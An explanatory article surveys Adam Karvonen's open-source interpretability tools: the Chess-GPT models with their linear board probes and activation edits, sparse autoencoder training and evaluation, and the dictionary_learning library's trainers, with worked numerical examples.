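# Adam Karvonen's open-source interpretability tools: Chess-GPT, dictionary_learning and SAEBench

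## Probes, sparse autoencoders and what Karvonen released

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words or, in some models, single characters), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out all of these numbers, but it is hard to know what they represent. Since the end of 2023, Adam Karvonen has been building and releasing open-source tools to help researchers interpret them.

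Karvonen came to the field from software engineering. According to his CV, he joined MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, in April 2024. He worked there under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and later with Owain Evans. He led the project behind *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which presents a technique for training a language model to answer questions in plain English about a model's internal numbers. By June 2026 he was mentoring others on *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), which improves on that technique and lists him as an independent researcher.

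### The releases in order

Chess-GPT, which came first and which Karvonen made alone, is a family of small language models trained only on the written moves of chess games. Karvonen announced the models in January 2024 in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* and put the game data and the code for studying them online. He called the work a Christmas break project. He took the model code from Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT repository and the research question from earlier work on the board game Othello by Kenneth Li and colleagues and by Nanda. The paper version, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024), followed in March, and the Conference on Language Modeling accepted it.

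Karvonen joined the development of dictionary_learning, a library for training sparse autoencoders, after others had started it. Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller released the first version in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, along with autoencoders for Pythia-70m, a small language model. The package's page, *Dictionary learning via sparse autoencoders on neural network activations*, now lists Marks, Karvonen and Mueller as developers. Karvonen says he "co-developed and maintained" the library.

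*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), by Karvonen, Wright and seven colleagues, used the library and the chess models together. The team trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on a chess model and more than 500 on an Othello model, and released them all. According to the paper's contribution statement, Karvonen was responsible for the infrastructure for the game models, and Marks and Can Rager for the basic dictionary learning framework.

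SAEBench, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, is the largest collaboration. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released a beta version on December 10, 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025. *SAEBench* (2025), the paper, appeared at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Karvonen, Rager, Johnny Lin, Curt Tigges and Joseph Bloom are equal first authors. The other ten, in alphabetical order, are Kola Ayonrinde, David Chanin, Arthur Conmy, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau, Marks, Callum McDougall, Nanda, Demian Till and Matthew Wearden.

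### Linear probes and interventions

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one token. In Chess-GPT, this list has 512 entries.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a stated property off an activation. For the chess models Karvonen used

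P = softmax(A · W)

where A is the activation, W is a table of 512 × 13 weights that training adjusts, and P holds a probability for each of the 13 things a square can contain: nothing, or one of six kinds of piece on either side. The softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Each probe handles one square at one layer, so a full board takes 64 of them. The labels cost nothing, because a chess program can replay the moves and report where every piece stands.

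The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier might work out the position by itself from traces of the move text, and its success would then be weak evidence about the model. A linear probe can't do this, because the position is not a linear function of the moves. If one multiplication recovers the position, the model must already have done the nonlinear computation. Karvonen also probed networks with random weights to see how much a probe could recover without training the model. Those probes classified about 75 percent of squares correctly, compared with 99.6 percent for the best trained model.

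Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the activation. The model could carry that information without using it to choose a move. A probe will also pick up anything that correlates with its label. Karvonen conceded in his first post that, in the case of his probe for player skill, the model might have learned some other feature that mostly correlates with skill.

To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher can intervene, which means changing the activation in the middle of a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. With a trained probe in hand this is just addition:

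x′ = x + αp

Here x is the activation, p is the probe's direction for something like "my pawn on c2", and α sets the size and sign of the change. An experimenter can subtract the pawn's direction from the activation and leave the input text alone. If the model uses that part of the activation to pick its moves, it should then play moves that are legal on a board without the pawn, even though the game record still has the pawn on it. In January 2024, Karvonen wrote that such tests would make the evidence stronger but that he had run out of time. He added them for the March paper.

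Interventions can affect more than their target because directions overlap. When Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, the model's representation of the other pawns also became less distinct. So if changing a direction alters the output as predicted, that is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but weaker evidence that the direction represents only the labeled feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

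A probe can only detect concepts that researchers choose to test for. Researchers also want to find concepts they haven't specified in advance. Karvonen explains in *An intuitive explanation of sparse autoencoders* that individual neurons are poor units for this because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model stores each concept as a direction in its activations. The model could then store more concepts than it has dimensions because only a few are active at any time.

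If that is right, it should be possible to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to, by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. At the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and the method spread quickly. In its basic form it has an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

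h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a weight matrix, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the result, h, is how strongly one latent, the basic unit of an SAE, is active. The decoder multiplies each latent's strength by its direction (a column of W_D), then sums these products and adds a second bias to produce the reconstruction, x̂.

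The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 norm of h, which here is the sum of the strengths, times a constant λ that the researcher picks. This penalty makes the SAE sparse. There are usually far more latents than numbers in the activation (4,096 or 8,192 latents for the chess model's 512 numbers), and without a penalty thousands could be active at once, which would be no easier to read than the original activation. The directions must also keep a length of one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the SAE sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

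An invented example, small enough to work out by hand, has activations of two numbers, three latents, a decoder bias of zero and λ = 1.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 1.5) | −7 | (0.6, 0.8) |

For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1 for latent 1, −6 + 4 = −2 for latent 2, and 6 + 6 − 7 = 5 for latent 3. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving h = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction, and the loss is 0 + 5 = 5.

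The strengths (3, 4, 0), which use latents 1 and 2, would also have given a perfect reconstruction, but their sum is 7, so training favors the answer with one latent. If latent 3 then drops to 4.5, the reconstruction becomes (2.7, 3.6), the squared error is 0.25, and the total loss falls to 4.75. The penalty therefore leads the SAE to underestimate latent strengths. Researchers call this shrinkage, and some later SAE variants were designed largely to fix it.

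Two numbers usually summarize how well an SAE has done. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so lower means sparser: h = (0, 0, 5) counts as 1 and h = (3, 4, 0) as 2. Researchers have mostly found the interpretable latents in SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200. The other number, loss recovered, measures how much of the model's next-token performance survives when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation:

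loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Each H is a cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. H_orig is the loss of the untouched model, H* is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss after zero ablation (setting the activation to zeros). If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, loss recovered is (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.95, a nearly perfect score even though the model's loss has risen by a fifth. When zero ablation ruins the model's predictions, almost any reconstruction scores well.

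### The missing ground truth

An SAE can score well on both reconstruction and sparsity and still be useless. In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case of an SAE with infinitely many latents and an L0 of 1. It could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly by using a separate latent for each one, yet provide no insight.

The invented example has a milder form of the same problem. The model that produced (3, 4) may represent two independent concepts there, at strengths 3 and 4, or one concept at strength 5. Both accounts fit exactly, and the loss is lower with the single latent whichever account is true. Deciding between them would require a list of the model's true features, which nobody has for a language model.

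Some researchers have used partial lists of concepts instead. *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* discusses an example from Anthropic, where researchers counted how many elements of the periodic table had a matching SAE feature. The elements cover only a tiny part of language, and even for them, a text search has trouble distinguishing lead the metal from lead the verb.

The rules of chess fix the exact position after any list of moves, which provides a ground truth, a set of independently known correct answers. In the board-game paper, Karvonen and colleagues described the chess position with 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 yes-or-no properties, such as "there is a knight on f3", and used them to define two scores. For coverage, they found the latent that best detects each property and averaged the F1 scores of these latents. F1 combines how often a detector is right when it fires with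 how many true cases it catches. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to pick out latents that are right at least 95 percent of the time when they fire, then tried to rebuild the positions in another 1,000 games from those latents alone.

| Chess, best result | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
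| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs recovered much of the board without chess labels, but they missed some information that the probes found in activations from the same layer. SAEs with 8,192 latents scored no better than SAEs with 4,096 on the older metrics, L0 and loss recovered, but they did better on the new board-based metrics.

The rules of chess supply the true position, but not the true features of the model. When Karvonen trained a probe on Chess-GPT to sort pieces into white and black, it classified 86 percent of squares correctly, against about 99 percent when he sorted them into the mover's own and the opponent's. The white and black labels were correct, but the model had not organized the board that way. The researchers also chose their list of strategic properties, such as pins, by hand, and they acknowledge that the scores depend on their preconceptions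 and apply only to the two games. SAEBench returns to ordinary language, which has no comparable ground truth, so it uses a range of partial tests.

### Four kinds of reuse

How far other people have used these tools is part of the evidence about them, but "used" can mean quite different things.

Researchers can use the released weights or data without changing them. *Interpretability of SAE features representing check*, for example, examines whether 30 SAE features that the board-game team had found to be perfect detectors of check are interpretable and matter to the chess model's prediction. Work like this can correct a mistaken interpretation of the weights, but any problems from their training still affect it.

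Forking or importing code is different because it produces new results with a shared program, including any bugs in it. For example, Karvonen trained Chess-GPT with a copy of nanoGPT, and the SAEBench team trained their SAEs with dictionary_learning.

Adding to a project means writing something that goes back into the shared version, as Karvonen did with dictionary_learning. The SAEBench team invites outsiders to contribute new evaluations.

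Finally, a researcher can reimplement the method in new code. For one of its tests, SAEBench has its own implementation of a procedure similar to one from EleutherAI, an open research group. Agreement between separate implementations is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same program, because a bug in one implementation is unlikely to appear in the other. Disagreement is harder to interpret because many details of the implementations may differ.

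A single paper can do several of these things. A citation alone doesn't count as any of them, because many papers cite a tool only to mention that it exists.

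## Chess-GPT: the models, the game data and the probing code

Chess-GPT grew out of a disappointing result with Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a language model trained on randomly generated Othello games kept track of the board, but the same methods worked poorly when they trained on 132,921 games between people. This was a serious limitation because people don't write at random, so a result that needs random data might not apply to ordinary language models. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset was too small. Chess is much more popular than Othello, so he could download 16 million human games, about 120 times as many.

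### Models, data and code

Karvonen trained two GPT-style models, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. Their input is a game in PGN, the standard text notation for chess, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Each character is one token, and 32 different characters are enough to write any game. Karvonen trained the models only to predict the next character. He didn't give them the rules or a picture of the board, and he didn't reward them for winning.

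The games were played on the free chess website Lichess over two months, by players of all skill levels. They total 6.5 billion characters, and each model went through them between nine and ten times. Training the smaller model took 72 hours on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and training the larger model took 38 hours on four of them.

Both models play reasonable chess. Karvonen tested them against Stockfish, a strong open-source chess program, at its weakest level, rated about 1300 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Counting a draw as half a win, the larger model scored 64 percent and the smaller one 46 percent. The larger model's moves were legal 99.8 percent of the time, and the smaller one's 99.6 percent. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the models weren't reciting games from memory. Their input is limited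 to 1,023 characters, or about 92 turns, so Karvonen stopped games at turn 90 and used Stockfish to determine who was ahead.

He released everything in five places, two of them on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets.

| Release | Use |
|---|---|
| nanoGPT fork | Training a Chess-GPT from scratch |
| chess_gpt_eval | Playing the models against Stockfish |
| chess_llm_interpretability | Training probes and editing activations |
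| chess_llms (Hugging Face) | Trained models |
| chess_games (Hugging Face) | Game datasets |

Besides the 16 million games, the dataset collection includes a set in which a superhuman version of Stockfish plays White against opponents of varying strength. Another set puts the result before each game, so that a user could try prompting a model with a win, and a separate set of 300,000 games is for training probes. The models include 31 snapshots of an 8-layer model at different points in its training on the Stockfish games. Researchers could use these snapshots to study when board tracking appears.

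Studying the models takes even less hardware than training them. All the experiments in *chess_llm_interpretability* fit in less than 1 GB of graphics memory, and Karvonen could train probes for the 8-layer model in about 10 minutes on an RTX 3050, a cheaper card. The repository includes some saved probes and a test suite that trains new ones and compares their accuracy with the expected values. Its script for board edits changes only one layer by default, so running it unmodified should give weaker results than the published ones. Karvonen recommends training a probe for each layer first.

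### Reading the board

Karvonen's board probes are more accurate when they classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of white and black. He trained one set of 64 probes only at points where White is about to move, and another only where Black is. For White, he read the activation at the period after each move number, as in "1." or "2.". A probe trained only on White's turns can treat "white knight" and "my knight" as the same thing. He trained the white-and-black probes as a single set on both players' turns. He guesses that the model learned one procedure for choosing a move and uses it for both sides.

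Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games that the models had not seen and tested them on another 10,000. The accuracy of 99.6 percent mentioned earlier is for the 16-layer model, and the 8-layer model reached 99.1 percent. (His January post has lower figures for the same two models, 98.6 and 98.0 percent. He reran some experiments with larger samples for the paper.)

The baseline of about 75 percent for random weights is high because much of a chess board is easy to guess. Half the squares start empty, and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time, so knowing how far the game has gone helps a lot. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) got 78 percent on their own chess model with a probe that saw only the latest token and its position in the text. But the easy squares don't explain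 the trained model's score. When Karvonen and colleagues left out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares, the probe's F1 score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

Accuracy per square can still give too rosy a picture of accuracy per board. A reader of the January post, where the headline figure was 99.2 percent, pointed out that this was consistent with getting only half of all positions completely right. At 99.6 percent the numbers look better. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of perfect boards would be

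0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77

The errors probably aren't independent, but even so, at least 74.4 percent of boards must be perfect. The average board has 64 × 0.004 = 0.256 wrong squares, and every imperfect board has at least one, so at most 25.6 percent of boards can be imperfect. If errors came in pairs, as they would when a probe puts a piece on the wrong square and leaves its real square empty, about 87 percent would be perfect. Karvonen's paper doesn't include the measured share. The probe may therefore get something wrong on as many as one board in four, even though the model almost never makes an illegal move. Either most of these errors don't affect the legality of the next move, or the model has information that the probe misses.

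The 8-layer model's board representation is most accurate at layer 6, while the 16-layer model doesn't reach similar accuracy until layer 12. This surprised Karvonen, who thought the efficient approach would be to work out the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. He took it as a sign that the model does many things in parallel.

One question Karvonen left open in January 2024 was how the model computes the board. Mei (2025) studied a GPT-2-style model trained on PGN games and proposed an algorithm for this in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*. The description fits Chess-GPT, but the abstract doesn't identify the model, so Mei may have reused Karvonen's weights or studied a new model.

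### Reading the players' skill

Games between people also have properties that random games lack, such as player skill. Estimating skill would help a model predict the next move, because strong and weak players choose different moves. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's Elo rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a model with random weights. Even the second error was fairly small because most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a poor guess was usually close.

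He then made the task easier to interpret by using the probe only to separate players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was 90.5 percent accurate on the 16-layer model, compared with 69.3 percent when the model had random weights. This gap is smaller than the one for the board, and a player's rating is less clearly defined than a piece's position. Karvonen also found that the skill probes on random models became more accurate in deeper layers, which he couldn't explain.

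### Deleting a piece

Karvonen first found the model's most likely move, say a pawn from c2 to c3. He then deleted that pawn with the edit from the previous section, x′ = x + αp, and sampled five new moves. The choice of piece matters because deleting an irrelevant one would leave most of the model's moves legal anyway. Karvonen repeated this procedure for 5,000 positions and counted how many of the sampled moves were legal on the real board and how many were legal on a board without the piece.

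| Legal moves (%) | Real board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, piece deleted | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, piece deleted | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The unedited model's moves are legal on the altered board 40.5 percent of the time, because it sometimes moves a different piece. The edit raises this to 92 percent.

The edited 16-layer model's moves were legal 6.6 percentage points more often on the altered board than on the real one. At least 6.6 percent of its moves must therefore have been legal only because the piece was gone. Karvonen's example is a queen moving to c2, where the pawn still stands according to the text. This is good evidence that the model treats the square as empty. If the edit had only discouraged the model from moving that pawn, without changing what it represents about the board, its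 moves would have been about as legal on both boards.

The edit is still crude. It blurs the positions of other pieces, and 8 percent of the moves remain illegal. If α is too small, the model makes the same moves as before, and if it is too large, the output turns into random characters. Karvonen could get about 98 percent legal moves by trying a range of α values for every position, but this is an upper limit because he had to check the results before choosing α. When he edited only one of the model's 8 layers, the success rate was 85.5 percent at the fifth layer and 7.7 percent at the first, which is much worse than with no edit. He reported the best results from the settings he tried, so the published rates may slightly overstate how well the edit works.

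He also tried more sophisticated methods, which he describes in his second post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*. He adjusted the activations by gradient descent (many small steps toward a desired probe output) and tried adding the direction for an empty square, but simply subtracting the piece's direction worked best.

### Changing the skill level

Karvonen's second intervention was meant to make the model play better or worse. To get a skill vector, he took the model's average activation in 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted its average activation in 2,000 games by weak players. He could then add this vector to the activations at every token or subtract it from them. A vector from the skill probe also worked, but slightly less well. Karvonen had the models play 5,000 games per setting against Stockfish at its weakest level, both from the normal starting position and from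 boards after 20 random moves.

| Win rate (%) | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard board | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, randomized board | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, standard board | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, randomized board | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Without an edit, the larger model's win rate falls from 69.6 to 16.7 percent on randomized boards. Karvonen suspected that the model was imitating weak players, though the drop could also mean that it had learned only shallow patterns, which fail in unfamiliar positions. The model was trained to predict the next character, not to win, and a game that opens with 20 random moves looks like a game between terrible players, so a good predictor would continue it with bad moves. When he ran the skill probe on 4,000 such games, it classified 99.4 percent as low skill.

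This would explain why the vector helps so much more on randomized boards. On those boards, the model can play better than it does, and adding the vector makes it continue the game as if the players were strong. It has less to gain on a standard board because it already predicts the moves of players who are, on average, better than it is. The average rating in the training games is 1690.

The 99.4 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Karvonen trained the probe on normal games and these games are very different. The increase in win rate is more convincing, because a clumsy edit could easily make a model play worse but is unlikely to make it win 2.6 times as often. Another reader suggested that random openings might push every game toward an even result. Karvonen checked this with two versions of Stockfish, and the stronger one won 81.2 percent of the time both with and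 without 20 random moves.

The vector recovers only half of what the larger model loses on randomized boards (26.5 of 52.9 percentage points). *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model* leaves two explanations open. The model may really be worse at positions unlike its training data, or a better edit might bring out more of its ability.

### Repeating the edits on another model

Austin Davis and Gita Sukthankar of the University of Central Florida have tested board edits on a chess model that they trained themselves. In the terms of the previous section, this is a reimplementation: they credit Karvonen for the method but use their own 12-layer model, game data and probes. Their model also reads a different notation, in which each token is a square, such as e2 or e4. (Their earlier paper isn't a case of reuse. Davis and Sukthankar (2024), in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, studied how an older model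 by Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues passes information between tokens, and did not draw on Chess-GPT.)

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, looked at how strong an edit should be. Instead of sampling moves, they added up the probability that the edited model gives to legal tokens on the altered board. With a suitable strength this came to 92 percent, except on the first move, which behaved differently. The best strength depends on the move number x, roughly as

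H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

where a strength of 1 makes the edit as long as the activation itself (after normalization). The best value falls quickly to about 0.3, and the range of values that work gets narrower as the game goes on. This may be part of the reason why Karvonen got better results when he chose α separately for each position.

In the 2026 paper, Davis and colleagues made almost 500,000 edits and got an average of 88.8 percent, compared with 41.0 percent for the unedited model. They also ran a control that Karvonen's paper lacks, adding a random vector of the same length. The model's first choice stayed the same 98.75 percent of the time with the random vector and 0.05 percent of the time with the probe's direction, so the effect comes from the direction of the edit and not just its size. Because they used a separate model and separate code, Karvonen's result is unlikely to be due to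 a bug or a quirk of Chess-GPT.

A random vector is a weak control, however. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examines a different chess model's direction for pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its king. Edits along this direction changed the model's evaluation of positions, but controls, including a placebo direction for a broader concept, revealed problems with the obvious interpretation. Nobody seems to have tested Chess-GPT's skill vector against a similar placebo, such as a direction for long games or quiet positions.

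Davis and colleagues also compared probe edits with edits based on SAEs. In their headline result, the model scores 88 percent with probe edits and 41 percent with SAE edits. The unedited model also scores 41 percent, so the SAE edits had almost no effect.

SAEs might still support such edits despite this result. The team used one SAE per layer, with an average L0 of about 14, below the range where researchers have usually found interpretable latents. They also applied the same edit strength to every kind of vector. Probes on the SAE latents classified at most 88 percent of squares correctly, against 95 percent for probes on the activations themselves, so the SAEs had already made some of the board harder to read. The team doubts that lost information is the main cause and instead blames the training objective, which doesn't reward an SAE for separating chess concepts. Testing SAEs at several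 levels of sparsity would help decide between these explanations.

Another experiment in the same paper supports the idea of an internal board without using probes. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. If the model represents the position and not just the history, its activations should be similar in these cases. They were, and the similarity grew in later layers. By the last layer, the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) was 0.70 higher than for average pairs. Some of this is expected, because the same position allows the same next moves, but the similarity was already well above average in the middle layers.

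### Other uses of the models and games

Researchers have reused the Chess-GPT weights mainly for work on SAEs, including the study of "check" features. Others have used the games to train new models.

To test whether a model could be made easier to interpret from the start, without an SAE, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained their own 8-layer models on Karvonen's Lichess data for *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They scored the models with the coverage metric from the board-game paper. When they made the small network of neurons inside each transformer layer four times wider than usual, its neurons reached a coverage of 0.53. A normal model with an SAE, with a similar total number of parameters, scored 0.45. The two scores are not fully comparable, because the SAE read the residual stream and not the neurons. The team used these findings to design a new kind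 of language model, which they also tested on ordinary text.

*ChessGPT-2*, a set of models on Hugging Face, is a more direct extension. Its developer trained models of seven sizes, from 26 million to 203 million parameters, using nanoGPT, the same 32-character vocabulary and mostly Karvonen's Stockfish games. A model with 36 narrow layers and 114 million parameters predicts the games almost as well as the largest one. The published results cover only prediction loss, so they don't show how well the models play or whether they represent the board more accurately.

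Similar settings don't always mean that someone reused Karvonen's work. *Transcendence* (2024) also trains models with 50 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32 symbols, but it uses its own set of about a billion Lichess games.

Chess-GPT is easy to study partly because it is an ordinary GPT. *chess_llm_interpretability* includes a notebook that converts the models to the format of TransformerLens, Nanda's general library for reading and editing activations. Some other chess models take the board directly as input, with one token per square. In August 2026, a developer releasing a library for these models wrote that there was still no shared infrastructure for interpreting them with interactive visualizations. The library's first version supports only Maia-3.

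## dictionary_learning: training sparse autoencoders

The SAEs for Chess-GPT were trained with dictionary_learning, a library that Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller had started for ordinary language models. They needed SAEs for another project, so they trained two sets on Pythia-70m. Marks guessed that these were "decent, but not amazing." In the set with 32,768 latents per SAE, more than three quarters of the latents at every layer were dead, meaning they almost never fired. Marks and Mueller later released better SAEs, trained on 2 billion tokens.

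### Who built what

An early README, preserved in a fork, lists only Marks and Mueller as developers. The current README and the recommended citation also include Karvonen. Between the two versions, the library gained trainers for BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, activation normalization, learning-rate decay and a script for running SAEBench. Neither README specifies who did which work, but a signed note in the code shows that Karvonen was involved in the TopK trainer. The team tried custom GPU code for that trainer but dropped it because it wasn't noticeably faster.

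The citation leaves out Can Rager, who worked on the basic framework with Marks. The board-game paper's contribution statement also credits Marks, Rager, Benjamin Wright, Rico Angell and Jannik Brinkmann with implementing the training algorithms. Karvonen isn't on that list, which suggests most of his work on the library came later.

### A training run, step by step

The library's end-to-end test is a convenient small example. It trains two SAEs with 4,096 latents each on layer 3 of Pythia-70m and takes about two minutes on an RTX 3090.

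The script first loads the model with nnsight, a package for reading and editing activations while a model runs. The user chooses which part of the model to study. This example uses the output of one layer, which is 512 numbers per token.

Next, an object called ActivationBuffer runs text through the model and stores the activations. In the test it holds 1,280 passages of 128 tokens, or 163,840 activations, and returns them in random batches of 8,192. Once half of them have been used, it refills with activations from new text. This avoids saving all the activations to disk, which for 2 billion tokens would take about 4 terabytes for a single layer (at four bytes per number). The batches are random because neighboring tokens come from the same passage, so without shuffling each batch would cover only a few topics.

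A trainer then runs the SAE on each batch, computes the loss and adjusts the weights. The test uses 10 million tokens, or about 1,220 batches. Several trainers can share a batch, so the language model runs only once however many SAEs the user is training. The function trainSAE manages this loop and saves each SAE's weights and settings at the end.

Before training, trainSAE can also rescale the activations. It uses about 100 batches to estimate their typical length,

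c = √(average of ‖x‖²)

and divides every activation by c. Without this step, the same sparsity penalty would have different effects at different layers. If activations double in length, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the penalty counts for half as much. Normalization makes it easier to reuse settings across layers and models.

People who download the SAE shouldn't have to know c, so trainSAE folds it back in before saving. This works because

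ReLU(W_E x/c + b_E) = (1/c) · ReLU(W_E x + c·b_E)

Multiplying the biases and any activation thresholds by c therefore gives an SAE that works on the original activations. The weight matrices stay the same. The invented SAE in the first section could have come from such a run with c = 5. During training, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and an encoder bias of −1.4 gives latent 3 a strength of 1.2 + 1.2 − 1.4 = 1. After training, the bias becomes −7, and the strength on the original activation is 6 + 6 − 7 = 5, as in the first section.

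The test compares its results with stored values, so it can reveal when a later change alters the results, but not a mistake already present when the developers recorded the values. It covers only the standard and TopK types.

### How the trainers enforce sparsity

Each type of SAE has its own trainer, and the trainers differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. The standard trainer uses an L1 penalty, which also shrinks the activations of the latents that remain active.

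One way to reduce shrinkage is p-annealing, which Wright, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Marks proposed as part of the board-game study. It replaces the L1 penalty with

λ Σ hᵢᵖ

where p starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 during training. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, all active latents cost nearly the same, so the penalty gets closer to simply counting them. In the invented example, the solution with two latents (3 and 4) costs 1.4 times as much as the solution with one latent (5) at p = 1, and 1.86 times as much at p = 0.2. Shrinking the single latent from 5 to 4.5 cuts the penalty by 10 percent at p = 1 but by only 2 percent at p = 0.2, so there is much less to gain from it.

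Training starts with p above 0.2 because a low p makes training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. As p falls, the trainer uses recent batches to adjust λ so that the overall strength of the penalty doesn't jump.

Google DeepMind's Gated SAEs split the encoder into two parts, one that determines which latents are on and another that determines how strong they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer pushes down the strengths used in the reconstruction. Gated SAEs require about 50 percent more computation per pass than a standard SAE.

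OpenAI's TopK SAEs keep the k strongest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance without a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of B tokens, keeping the B × k strongest activations wherever they occur. Here is an example with two tokens, four latents and k = 2.

| | Strengths before selection | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
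| Token A | 9, 7, 6, 1 | 9, 7 | 9, 7, 6 |
| Token B | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 5, 2 | 5 |

Both methods keep four activations, but TopK must drop a 6 from token A while keeping a 2 on token B. Suppose the four directions are at right angles and would together reconstruct both tokens perfectly. The total squared error is 6² + 1² + 1² = 38 for TopK and 1² + 2² + 1² = 6 for BatchTopK.

The drawback is that the result for one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. To avoid this after training, the trainer tracks a running average of the smallest activation kept in each batch (5 in the example), and the finished SAE uses this average as a fixed threshold. The SAE's L0 can therefore differ from k on text unlike the training data.

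The TopK and BatchTopK trainers also try to revive dead latents. If a latent hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, an extra loss term trains it to reconstruct whatever the active latents missed.

JumpReLU SAEs, also from Google DeepMind, learn a separate threshold for each latent. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it stay unchanged. The library's trainer penalizes the distance between L0, the number of active latents, and a user-chosen target. Because L0 changes in steps, it provides no useful gradient, so the trainer uses an approximate one near each threshold. It doesn't use the original paper's learning-rate and sparsity schedules. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, few practitioners use JumpReLU because BatchTopK is much easier to train. The post recommends a newer training method from Anthropic, which SAELens, another SAE library,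 now supports.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Making an SAE wider can make its latents for general concepts less reliable. For example, an SAE might have one latent for animals and another for dogs. Text about dogs should activate both, but the SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the animal direction to the dog direction. The "animal" latent then fires on every animal except dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption.

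Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a method to prevent it, with Karvonen as one of the four authors. They trained several nested dictionaries at once, using the loss

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α·L_aux

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone and L_aux is the extra term for dead latents. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, a post on the method, there are five sizes, the largest with 36,864 latents. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct text about dogs without help from the later, more specific latents. If "animal" is among its latents, it needs to fire on dogs as well.

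On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and on a model trained on simple stories, these SAEs had less absorption and were better at isolating and removing chosen concepts. Their reconstructions were slightly worse, as one would expect when the early latents have to serve several reconstructions at once. The library includes a Matryoshka trainer based on BatchTopK, spelled "Matroyshka" in the code.

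### When to use it

Karvonen recommends dictionary_learning to people who want to experiment with SAEs. A new SAE type fits in a single file of about 350 lines, and the existing types serve as baselines. He estimated that training six SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on 200 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B takes six hours on an RTX 3090 and costs about $1.20.
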